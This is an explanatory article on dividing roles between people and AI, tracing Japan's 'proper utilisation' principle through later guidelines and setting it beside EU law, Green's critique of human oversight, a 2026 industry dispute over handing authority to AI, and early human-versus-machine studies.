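# The principle of proper utilisation: dividing roles between people and AI and keeping AI within its intended scope

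## What the principle of proper utilisation says

The principle of proper utilisation is a voluntary rule for people and organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI). Under it, users should use an AI system within a suitable scope and in a suitable manner, and divide roles properly between people and the system and among themselves. A Japanese government forum proposed the principle under that name in 2018, as the first of ten for the use of AI. The current official guidelines no longer have a principle of that name but keep much of its content.

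When a bank screens loan applications with AI, the software company that makes the system and offers it to banks is the provider. The bank uses the system for its own purposes, so it is the deployer, or "AI business user" in current Japanese usage. The applicant is the affected person, who doesn't use the system and may not know it exists but is subject to the outcome. The software company will have had particular purposes, users and conditions in mind, such as scoring applications for small consumer loans, with trained loan officers reading the scores. These make up the intended use, which EU law calls the "intended purpose". If the bank starts to score restaurant owners who want to refinance a lease, it has left the intended use, and it may get no warning because the system will produce scores for them too.

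The bank also has to choose whether to approve or reject each application automatically based on the score, or have a loan officer read the score and decide. This choice is role allocation, which means deciding which parts of a task a person does, which parts the AI does, and who makes the final decision. The final decision is the one that takes effect, regardless of who or what prepared it. An officer who signs each application formally makes that decision. But an officer who goes through hundreds of scores a week, nearly all of them sensible, may stop opening the files, and then the score alone determines the outcome. This tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias.

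### The wording of 2018

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) has held the Conference toward AI Network Society since October 2016. According to its *Report 2022* (2022), the Conference deliberates on the social, economic, ethical and legal issues that come with networked AI. After Japan introduced principles for AI development at a G7 ministers' meeting in April 2016, the Conference first addressed developers, publishing draft guidelines for research and development in July 2017 as a basis for international talks. A year later, it addressed users in its *Draft AI Utilization Principles* (2018).

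The reason it gave was technical. An AI system may keep learning after its release, so its outputs or even its program may change during use, and some matters therefore fall to users rather than developers. The final version, the Conference toward AI Network Society's *AI Utilization Guidelines* (2019), adds that a list of matters for users helps to work out what to expect of developers, users and data suppliers respectively. The second reason is stronger, because even if a provider freezes a model before release so that it learns nothing more, the bank still chooses which applicants to score and who reads the scores.

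The one-sentence principle is that users should try to "utilize AI systems or AI services in a proper scope and manner" and "under the proper assignment of roles between humans and AI systems, or among users". It does not define "proper", but the Conference elaborated on the term with a list of points to discuss.

"Users" here covers businesses that supply AI services to others, businesses that use AI in their own work, and consumers. In one of the Conference's examples, a loan-screening system, the maker of the system is both developer and AI service provider, because it continues to supply updates and further training after the sale. The financial institution is the end user, and the applicant is an "indirect user", someone who receives a service that an end user provides with the help of AI. In another example, a driverless taxi, the vehicle manufacturer and the taxi company are both providers,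 the passenger is the end user, and a pedestrian whom the taxi might hit is a third party. Roles "among users" therefore means, for instance, what the system's maker does and what the financial institution does, or what the taxi company may leave to its passengers.

The Conference expected users to base the scope and manner of their use on what developers tell them, while taking account of the social setting. Before use, they should learn the benefits, risks and proper uses, and acquire the skills the system requires. During use, they should check regularly that they are still within a suitable scope, keep the software updated and have the equipment inspected. Providers and business users were also expected to balance benefits against risks and to consider, among other things, the active use of AI for productivity. On that reading, a bank can fall short by using a good system too little as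 well as too much.

The draft is more tentative about how to divide roles between people and AI. Under the draft, people should decide whether and how to use an AI's judgments where this is "necessary and possible", for example in medical care. But the Conference left open how to judge necessity, and gave only four examples of possible criteria.

It gave two considerations for dividing roles among users: how much ability and knowledge can be expected of each user, and how easily each can take the measures in question. Whoever takes on a role is also responsible for it. In the loan case, usually only the software company can retrain the model, and only the bank can call an applicant to ask about a gap in employment, so those tasks are easy to divide. Dividing roles is harder when the party that knows about a problem can't fix it, as when a loan officer notices that the scores have drifted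 but has no power to withdraw the system.

The Conference called the principles "soft law", meaning non-regulatory and non-binding, and offered them for international discussion because AI services cross borders over networks. Under the 2019 guidelines, users choose which of the ten principles matter for their purpose and then decide on their own measures. According to the Conference, companies that take such steps may win the confidence of consumers and third parties, which may increase demand for their services.

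### What providers should tell users

The final principles of August 2019 kept the sentence almost unchanged but cut the points beneath it from six to three: scope and manner, human intervention, and cooperation among those involved when something goes wrong. Role assignment among users no longer had its own heading and became a general aim in the document's basic philosophies. The principles instead gave more detail on who should give what information to whom.

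That detail is in an attachment, the Conference toward AI Network Society's *Detailed Explanation on Key Points Concerning AI Utilization Principles* (2019). It says a provider should tell users what the AI is for, how to use it, and what benefits and risks come from its nature and from how people use it. The provider should explain how and how often to check that use is still within the intended scope, and what may happen if nobody checks. These checks matter most for systems that update themselves. The provider should also tell users about the updates, inspections and repairs that keep the system working and reduce its risks.

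Providers should give this information before use begins. If they cannot, they should have a way to respond to consumer feedback, in proportion to the risk. After a fault is discovered and before a fix is released, they should warn users about the fault. Where use of the AI could harm life, body or property, the Conference expected providers to confirm beforehand that a prospective user is reliable. It added that they may need to keep logs of inputs and outputs afterwards to check that no end user is misusing the system.

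Under this principle, the software company should tell the bank before the contract starts that the system is for consumer loans, and should give the bank a way to check whether it is still using the system for that purpose. The bank has to understand its own purpose and the system's capability. Neither party can settle the proper scope alone, because the software company does not know the bank's customers and the bank does not know the training data.

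The Conference "expected" businesses to take measures but only "recommended" them to consumers. It recommended that consumers learn what the system is for, check their own use from time to time, and report problems to the maker.

### When a person should step in

By 2019 the four example criteria for human intervention had become five. Providers and business users should weigh them according to the field and the application:

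- the nature of the rights and interests that the AI's decision affects, and the wishes of the people who hold them;
- how reliable the AI's decision is, compared with a person's;
- how much time there is for a person to decide;
- what ability one can expect of the user who would decide;
- how much protection the thing under judgment needs.

The English translation obscures two of these criteria. It mentions only the rights of "end users", which in the loan case would mean the bank. The Japanese original, the Conference toward AI Network Society's *ＡＩ利活用原則の各論点に対する詳説* (2019), has "end users and others", which could include the applicant. The last criterion, new in 2019, is also clearer in Japanese, where it concerns the need for protection. The Conference's example contrasts individual applications made by people with mass applications made by an AI.

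The criteria give these results for a loan application and for the driverless taxi when a pedestrian steps into the road.

| Criterion | Loan application | Taxi and pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Rights, interests and wishes | Access to credit: leans to a person, though some applicants will prefer a quick answer | Life and limb: leans to a person |
| Reliability compared with a person | Leans to the AI if its forecasts beat the officers' | Leans to the AI if it brakes sooner and more surely than a driver |
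| Time for a person to decide | Hours or days: leaves room for a person | A second or two: leaves almost none |
| Ability of the person who would decide | Trained officer: leans to a person | Passenger who may not drive: leans to the AI |
| Need for protection | Individual human applicant: leans to a person | Very high: leans to a person |

The taxi is the easier case, although it looks harder. The Conference asked for human intervention only where it is both necessary and possible. The stakes and the need for protection help determine whether it is necessary, while time and ability help determine whether it is possible. If nobody can react in time, a person cannot be in charge at that moment, however grave the harm. The human decision has to come earlier, when the taxi company chooses the streets, speeds and weather in which the vehicle may run, which is again a matter of scope.

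The loan decision cannot be settled that way, because a person could make it. Suppose that the system misjudges 8 applicants in 100 and the officers, working alone, misjudge 12. Reliability then favours the system, but the applicant's right to a careful hearing favours the officer. Even the criterion of rights and interests supports both sides, since an applicant has an interest in a correct answer and in an answer from a human being. The Conference called the criteria examples and did not weight or rank them. Two banks could therefore apply all five in good faith and reach opposite arrangements, and nothing in the guidance would show either to be wrong.

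The comparison of reliability is also incomplete, because it covers only the AI alone and the person alone, while the bank usually plans to combine them. Officers who see the score may do better than officers who do not, which is called augmentation, and still do worse than the score by itself. There is synergy, also called complementarity, only if the pair does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. A bank that cares about correct decisions needs to know which of these it has, and it cannot learn this from the two error rates above.

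The bank can also divide the work differently for different kinds of application. With deferral, a rule sends some cases to a person and leaves the rest to the AI. The officer might review every proposed refusal and every applicant with an unusual income, while the AI handles clear approvals alone. The criteria suit such a rule quite well if the bank applies them to classes of application rather than to lending as a whole.

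The example attached to the last criterion has become harder to apply since 2019. An AI agent is an AI system that acts towards a goal with some autonomy, for example by sending messages or making payments. If a customer's agent applies to forty lenders overnight, these are in a sense mass applications by an AI. The example would suggest that they need less protection, even though one person's credit is at stake in all forty.

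Under the separate principle of fairness, the Conference listed three more circumstances in which a person may be needed: when the future is hard to predict statistically, when a decision needs reasons that people can accept, and when social bias in the training data makes discrimination likely. Its examples for the first two were personnel decisions. All three can arise in lending, where they are reasons to give the officer a larger role, though they don't determine how much larger.

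### The reviewer who never disagrees

Putting a person in the process does not guarantee human judgment. The Conference warned that a person who makes the final decision based on an AI's decision may end up never departing from it. This concern is close to automation bias, though the English text does not use that term, and it applies directly to the loan officer with hundreds of scores to get through.

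The remedy was to specify in advance what the reviewer must judge. A bank might require the officer to check whether the applicant's income has changed since the date of the data, whether the documents match the form, and whether the file contains anything relevant to repayment that the system does not use as an input. Because the score cannot answer these questions, they give the officer much more to judge than an instruction to "review the score" would.

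The Conference added the condition that the reviewer must have an explanation of the AI's decision, which requires a system that can supply one. It also suggested checking the AI by running a second AI over the same case, or by changing the input slightly (perturbing it) and watching the output. If an extra 1% of income turns a refusal into an approval, the officer learns that the case is close. These ideas are reasonable, but the Conference cited no trial of any of them. Reviewers can also end up answering a list of questions mechanically.

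A bank also has an incentive to describe its officers as the ones who decide. In its notes on accountability, the Conference expected businesses to publish a policy on their use of AI when the AI's judgment directly affects consumers or third parties. It relaxed this expectation for cases where the AI only drafts and the arrangements ensure, in substance, that a person makes the final judgment. Whether the bank's description is true depends on whether its officers make the final judgment in substance, and how often they depart from the score would be one obvious piece of evidence.

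### Responsibility before, during and after a handover

The 2019 guidance deals separately with handover in machines that move, when control passes from the AI to a person or back. If a system is to shift to manual operation under certain conditions, the parties must make clear in advance where responsibility lies before, during and after the shift. The Conference called this "necessary", a firmer word than the "expected" it used for most of the document.

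The rule exists because responsibility can be unclear while control is passing between the AI and a person. Suppose that a car's system meets roadworks it cannot handle and gives the driver ten seconds to take the wheel. During those seconds the car is still moving while the driver looks up and finds the mirrors, and each side can later blame the other for what happens. The Conference did not say who should be responsible for this period, only that the parties should know beforehand. It also expected providers to explain to end users when and how control shifts, and to carry out the necessary training. This partly answers the objection that drivers cannot fairly be held responsible for a task they were not prepared for, but it does not help when the handover comes too late for even a well-trained driver.

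### From a named principle to "proper use"

In April 2024 MIC and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) replaced the Conference's documents with a single text for businesses, outlined in their *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.0"* (2024), dated 19 April. The ministries merged the 2017 draft guidelines for developers, the 2019 guidelines for users, and METI's guidance on putting AI principles into practice. The current edition, MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), is dated 31 March. It is also non-binding, though the ministries remind companies that they may lose business if society finds their efforts insufficient.

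The new text still has ten principles, but proper utilisation is no longer one of them. "Proper use (of AI)" is now an item under Safety, where the ministries call on each business to develop, provide or use AI within the range it can control, and to prevent damage from uses that depart from the intended purpose. They also recommend measures such as human intervention for generative AI, whose polished output can mislead people or infringe someone's intellectual property.

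How a business finds the proper scope has also changed. The developer works out and communicates the expected scope within which people can use the AI safely. The provider keeps to that scope, examines how its customers' circumstances differ from those the developer expected, and periodically checks that the system still serves proper purposes. The business user follows the provider's instructions and keeps to the provider's scope. A chart in MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026) describes the business user's task as continuing the proper use "intended by the AI developer and AI provider".

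In 2019 the bank had to recognise its own purpose and the social context, starting from the developer's information. Now it must first of all keep its use of the AI within limits set by the software company. Under a general passage, every business should still understand the purposes and social context of its AI, but the emphasis has moved from the user's judgment to the user's compliance. This gives the bank a clearer duty and makes it more dependent on how well the software company set the limits.

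Much of the advice on human judgment survives, spread across several principles. Under Fairness, businesses should consider timely human intervention rather than let AI decide alone. The ministries now use and define the term "automation bias". They recommend training in the limits of AI and a habit of independently considering the grounds for a decision before approving it. They are more specific than the Conference was about evaluations of individuals. A business that intends to use AI output to evaluate someone should notify that person, have a human make a reasonable judgment with automation bias in mind, and give an explanation on request. The loan applicant is arguably better off with this than with five unweighted criteria. Businesses should also use contracts or voluntary commitments to settle who is responsible for what.

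Most of the losses concern role allocation. The main text omits the five criteria, the rule on handovers and any counterpart to the call for a "proper assignment of roles between humans and AI systems". The ministries leave methods to an appendix, which now also covers AI agents. The division of tasks between people and AI comes up only under education, where the ministries assume that it will change as generative AI spreads and want businesses to discuss retraining. This division, which users were expected to get right in 2018, is in 2026 closer to a trend they should prepare for. The guidelines also address only businesses, so the Conference's earlier advice to private users has no direct successor there.

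KDDI, a Japanese telecommunications group, publishes principles for its own research and use of AI. The second repeats the Conference's sentence nearly word for word, including the assignment of roles between humans and AI systems or among users. The third adds that users should allow human decisions to intervene, where necessary and possible, on whether and how to use an AI's decision. KDDI's published principles are as vague as the original wording, since they do not specify what scope is proper for which system or who decides that a human decision is necessary.

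Role allocation also returned to official guidance in April 2026, when the economy ministry, METI, issued *ＡＩ利活用における民事責任の解釈適用に関する手引き* (2026), a guide to civil liability in the use of AI. The lawyers Shirane and Yasuda (2026), in *経済産業省による「AI利活用における民事責任の解釈適用に関する手引き」の公表*, explain that its main distinction is between AI that assists or supports a person and AI that people rely on or that takes a person's place. An image generator is an example of the first kind, and a system that inspects the appearance of products is an example of the second. In the inspection case, the type of AI is considered before the liability of the firm that carries out the inspections and of the firm that developed the AI service.

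## The case for leaving the final decision to a person

Applying the Conference's five criteria case by case leaves some decisions to the AI. On a stronger view, a person should make the final decision whenever it seriously affects somebody else, however good the AI becomes. AI could still do much of the preparation. The bank could buy the scoring system and show the scores to its loan officers, but an officer would have to consider each application before deciding to refuse it.

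### Four arguments, and how they fare against a better AI

The most familiar argument is that someone must be answerable. An officer who wrongly refuses a loan can explain the refusal, admit the mistake and face discipline for carelessness. A model may produce an explanation, but it faces no penalty for being wrong. Greater accuracy would not solve this, since even a very accurate system makes some mistakes and somebody has to answer for them. But a person can answer for a system without making each decision, provided they have real power over it. The directors of a railway answer for its automatic signals without approving each change from red to green, and a bank's directors could answer for its scoring system in the same way.

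The affected person must also be able to contest the decision. An applicant may know that the bank has confused two people with the same name, but that only helps if somebody will listen and can change the outcome. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, notes that people subject to automated decisions often get neither notice nor a real chance to inspect and challenge them. The argument still applies if the AI becomes more accurate. If it errs in 1 case in 100 and the bank handles 50,000 applications a year, 500 applicants have a legitimate complaint. However, they need a hearing after the refusal, which the bank could offer while letting the AI make the first decision.

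The argument that some relevant facts are not in the data weakens the most as AI improves. Green makes this argument about judges, police officers, teachers and social workers, who apply public policy to individuals. They need discretion because they meet situations that nobody foresaw, whereas an algorithm follows rules fixed in advance and cannot adapt to a novel case. This was a better description of the risk scores of 2021 than it is of a current language model, which can read an applicant's letter and ask questions about it. If such a system were more accurate than any person even in unusual cases, the missing facts would no longer be a reason to prefer the person.

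Part of the argument would remain, because some decisions have no single correct answer for a system to get right. A judge who sentences an offender has to weigh the risk of another crime against fairness, punishment and the offender's circumstances. Green therefore thinks that governments may use machine learning for pure prediction problems, but not for decisions that balance a prediction against other factors. An AI could propose a balance, perhaps a very sensible one, but that would not settle whether it has the authority to decide for everyone else.

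Finally, being judged by a person may matter in itself. Someone who is about to lose a home or a child may be owed the attention of a person who understands what the loss means. Green cites research in which people regard algorithms' decisions as less fair and less trustworthy than human ones, and find it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. Such attitudes could change with familiarity, but the moral claim does not depend on them, and it would hold however accurate the AI became.

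However, leaving the final decision to a person can lead to more mistakes. With the error rates supposed earlier, 8 in 100 for the system and 12 in 100 for the officers, a bank with 10,000 applicants would misjudge 400 more of them if officers made the final decision. Some of those 400 would surely rather have had a correct decision than a human one. And if an officer signs without opening the file, the applicant's case gets no human attention.

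Supporters of this view make their strongest case when they accept that the AI may predict better and argue from authority instead. Refusing someone benefits or sending them to prison is an exercise of power over them, and supporters think such power should belong to people who can answer for it and who owe the affected person a hearing. This argument is much more convincing for a court than for a bank setting a credit card limit.

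### How EU law expresses the view

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the law's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. These exceptions permit a good deal of automation, but an organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

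Much depends on what counts as a "decision". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to interpret that word in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates the probability that a consumer will repay a debt and supplies this score to banks and other businesses. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she said were incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but treated the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

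If the Court had accepted this, it would have left a gap. SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not have explained it because lenders generally don't have the information to do so. The Court closed the gap by treating the calculation of the score as a decision in its own right when the recipient "draws strongly" on it. It relied on a finding by the German court that banks refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score is too low.

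According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22. The judges read it as a prohibition in principle that applies even if the affected person does not invoke it. They did not settle whether German law provides a valid exception for credit scoring, and returned that question to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, according to the law firm A&O Shearman.

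Under the ruling, what happens in practice matters more than the formal division of roles. The case concerned an outside agency, but its reasoning also poses a problem for any bank whose officers sign decisions that simply follow the score. The Court set no threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score, so it's less clear how the reasoning applies if officers depart from the score in, say, 15 cases out of 100.

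Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them during use. High-risk systems include most of those that assess a person's creditworthiness. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system.

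Laws rarely name psychological tendencies, but the AI Act names automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, observe that it is the only cognitive bias in the text and that the legislative history does not explain why. They also think the Act is wrong to make the provider responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, because the bias also arises from the setting in which people use the system, which the deployer largely controls. A software company can put a warning on the screen, for example, but it can't do much about a bank that gives each officer 60 files a day.

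Human oversight requirements are also hard to enforce. An inspector can check that a stop button exists, but can hardly check whether an officer was aware of automation bias at a given time. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) raises the same problem with the word "effective", since there is no clear standard for when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough.

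### Green's criticism of human oversight

Green, a researcher then at the University of Michigan, argued in 2021 that such rules rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms. Green drew on a survey of 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in government. Twenty-three were laws or bills, 8 were official guidance, and 10 concerned controversial risk assessments used in criminal justice and child welfare in the United States. Twenty of the documents restricted fully automated decisions, 14 emphasised the discretion of the official using the algorithm, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement.

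Green argues that all three approaches fail. An agency can avoid a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by having someone sign them, though the SCHUFA ruling has since partly answered this objection. Discretion does not help if people use it badly. Police in London who worked with live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States made the opposite mistake and often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, in many cases treating Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

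None of the seven documents precisely defined "meaningful" involvement, and Green found little support for the usual ways of achieving it. Explanations can increase people's trust in an algorithm even when it is wrong, and automation bias persists after training. Green attributes these failures to the task itself. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to catch its errors, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

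Green's second objection is that oversight rules make it easier to adopt poor systems and harder to hold the people who chose them responsible. The Austrian employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps to decide what support jobseekers get. When critics pointed to its limitations, the agency described it as a "second opinion" for staff to review. If such a system does harm, the official who followed it tends to get the blame, despite having had no say in buying or designing it.

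The clearest example of muddled reasoning is *State v. Loomis* (2016), where the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is pointless unless it can change sentences, and that it has to be good enough to be used that way.

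Green proposes to replace human oversight, as the main safeguard, with "institutional oversight". An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm belongs in the decision at all. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the system, and Green gives police facial recognition as an example. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

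- if the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can decide mostly or entirely by itself;
- if the decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it;
- in the mixed cases people decide by default, and the algorithm has a part only where careful research shows that it helps them.

An agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together would have to test the combination before adopting it, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with the officials who would use it. It would also need a plan for monitoring overrides once the system is in use. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Green models this requirement on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

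Much of this supports the case for human decisions. Green wants people to decide alone where discretion matters most and the algorithm cannot be trusted, and objects only to adding a person to a doubtful system and calling it safe. The criticism is strongest against the argument from missing facts, because we can use evidence about outcomes to test whether reviewers notice what the data leave out. It bears less on the claim that people are owed a human judge, which no measurement of outcomes could refute, though anyone who relies on that claim should want the judge to do more than sign off on the algorithm's output.

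### Competence, time and authority

Defenders of human review can reply that most of the failures Green describes come from reviewers who had no real chance to succeed. In their view, review works if the reviewer knows the subject and the system, has time to examine the case, and can reject the output without being penalised. The AI Act adopts part of this idea by requiring deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The strictest version, in *Article 14*(5), covers systems that identify people from biometric data such as faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

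Time is the easiest condition for organisations to check. Suppose an officer reviews 300 applications in a 37.5-hour week. That leaves seven and a half minutes for each, including the paperwork. If the officer reviews only the proposed refusals, and these are one in five applications, there are 60 files a week and 37.5 minutes for each. No person then reviews the approvals, but the officer has time to properly review the decisions where applicants have most to lose.

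Green concedes that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were able to override many of a screening algorithm's errors, and that it can help to have people reach a preliminary decision before they see an algorithm's suggestion. Green calls it an open empirical question how much such measures could improve oversight.

Even so, the three conditions may not be sufficient. American judges are competent and have full authority, though they often lack time, and Green presents evidence that many of them used risk scores badly. Authority also depends on small administrative choices. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override, which may prevent careless overrides but also makes it easier to agree with the algorithm. The conditions are better understood as the minimum for a trial to be worth running. Later experiments on joint performance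 show more fully what happens when these conditions are met.

### What people want to delegate and what they want to keep

People have their own views on how to divide tasks between themselves and AI. For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults about AI agents that could carry out whole tasks for them. The survey ran from April to July 2026 and covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, from booking travel to coping with distress. Each respondent rated one randomly chosen task from each area, for a total of 2,601 ratings.

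The main question was how much of a task people would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. People wanted it to do the entire task in 15.0% of ratings and none of it in 16.0%. The most common answers were "a lot" (25.8%) and "a moderate amount" (25.6%). On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task), travel scored highest at 2.40, just ahead of communication at 2.37. Workplace tasks averaged 1.96 and physical health 1.95. Mental health and emotional support scored lowest at 1.51, and people wanted no automation in 31.8% of ratings in that category.

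Trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of how much automation people wanted. Each extra point of trust, on a five-point scale, was associated with about half a point more desired automation. People who worried that life would become less fulfilling wanted slightly less automation. Average trust was lower for an AI agent alone (3.02) than for a human worker (3.41) or a team of both (3.43).

Those who wanted at least some automation could also describe in their own words how the AI should do the task. One person was happy for it to adjust health routines "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Wheeler and colleagues call this "bounded autonomy" and describe it as a recurring preference, but their figures support that only modestly. Of the 2,156 answers they could classify, 48.0% asked the AI to carry out the task itself and 66.2% asked for help or collaboration,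 with some asking for both. Only 8.8%, roughly 190 answers, explicitly kept approval, an override or the final say for the person. The true share may be higher, since the question did not mention approval and people may have taken it for granted.

The tasks were hypothetical, and the sample was unusually comfortable with AI, with 61.9% having a positive attitude to it and 88.2% considering themselves at least moderately knowledgeable. More importantly for this question, respondents were mostly delegating their own affairs, and someone who lets an agent book a flight can cancel it. The survey did not cover how people feel when a bank or a benefits office delegates a decision about them, which is where the case for a human decision is strongest.

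### The dispute over handing society's decisions to AI

In November 2026, leading figures in the AI industry argued publicly about the same issue on a much larger scale. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's head of strategic futures, discussed how people can keep control of their institutions as AI becomes more capable. The essay grew out of an October lecture at Harvard. Ball told the audience that the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governing bodies, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball urged them to reject this future, and said that people in the industry agreed on it because they thought it inevitable, not because they thought it good.

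In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by the news site Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported that many people at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, thought it good in some cases to hand authority to AI. According to Mills's sources, some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and often should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Proponents argue that once an AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing it control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they think should largely replace human drivers once statistics show that the cars are safer.

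Rival executives objected to a handover to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Mills's report also quoted remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

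Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to claim he thinks people should surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that a society should not give up legitimacy or self-determination to become safer or more efficient. Castro reports that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a ruler with central authority decided more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-government. This applies the argument from authority to a whole society, and it too holds even if AI decides better than people do.

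Amodei's main complaint was that the Axios report had confused AI governing society, which Amodei opposes, with AI completing a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Amodei's view of automating whole tasks is mixed. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes Amodei's judgment that more automation is "clearly desirable in many cases and will save a lot of lives". But Amodei would accept limits on AI that builds the next generation of AI with too little supervision, and thought some uses might have to slow down or stop to protect jobs.

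Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, sided with Amodei on this point. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that Amodei's post did not address the earlier remarks.

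On paper the two sides are close, since both reject government by AI and both sell systems that do more and more work without a person. Amodei's distinction is clear for a parliament or a cancer drug, but much less clear for a refused loan, a benefits claim or a prison sentence. A system could complete each of these tasks from beginning to end, but each is also a small act of government or of private power over somebody. A state could automate all its benefits decisions one at a time without ever voting to be governed by AI, and its claimants might still find the result hard to distinguish from government by AI.

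## The case for giving each task to whoever does it better

Engineers and statisticians have mostly divided work by performance, without considering who should have authority. In their view, a task should go to whichever person or machine does it better, and be reassigned if the other becomes better. A bank, for example, would have its loan officers handle only the applications on which they make fewer mistakes than the scoring system. It could test this arrangement by counting errors.

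### Fitts's list

Around 1950, when the United States was planning a new air traffic control system, ten psychologists studied which tasks should go to controllers and pilots and which to machines. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), compared the abilities of people and machines in eleven items, now known as the Fitts list. Entries in the same row of this table are not matched pairs.

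| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Reacting fast and applying great force smoothly |
| Recognising patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and changing procedure | Holding information briefly, then erasing all of it |
| Keeping a great deal in memory for years and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
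| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Judgement | |

Measurements supported some items. In an experiment, pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented took an average of 1.55 seconds to start levelling the aircraft once they could see again. An autopilot would have reacted much faster. The group acknowledged that other items were little better than informed opinion. It also warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future".

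The warning was wise, because in 1951 nobody had built a machine that could reason inductively, which means forming a general rule from many particular cases, and a scoring model now does something very like that when a software company trains it on past loans. The MIT engineer Sheridan, in *Automation as alien*, calls the list "well out of date", because sensors and computers have overtaken people on many of the abilities in the left-hand column. Other critics reject the idea of dividing work by a list of strengths, but one can also keep the idea and replace the list with current measurements.

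The group's advice on monitoring has held up better. They considered automatic control with a person watching, ready to take over if the equipment failed. They thought this was one of the worst kinds of work for keeping anyone alert, and doubted that a bored controller could take charge in an emergency without having followed the traffic beforehand. They preferred to have machines monitor people. Equipment could, for example, prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of airspace.

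Checking is therefore a task like any other, and Fitts and colleagues thought people did it badly. A bank that automates its decisions and has officers monitor the scores gives them a job that the 1951 report advised against. The bank would follow the report more closely if officers made the decisions and software flagged any that seemed inconsistent with the file.

### Meehl and the broken leg

Judgement was on the human side of the list, but psychologists were already testing it against simple formulas. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected the results in a 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The book compared clinical prediction, in which a person combines the facts in their head, with statistical prediction, in which a formula or table combines them the same way every time.

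*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) emphasised that the two methods differ in how they combine information, not in where it comes from. A psychiatrist's impression of a patient can be one of the numbers in the formula. In an early study of patients who received shock therapy, the equation used rather vague impressions of the kind that psychiatrists form in their ordinary work, and it still predicted the outcome much better than the psychiatric staff did. People may thus be good at noticing things but poor at weighing them, in which case the officer should supply inputs to the score and let the software add them up.

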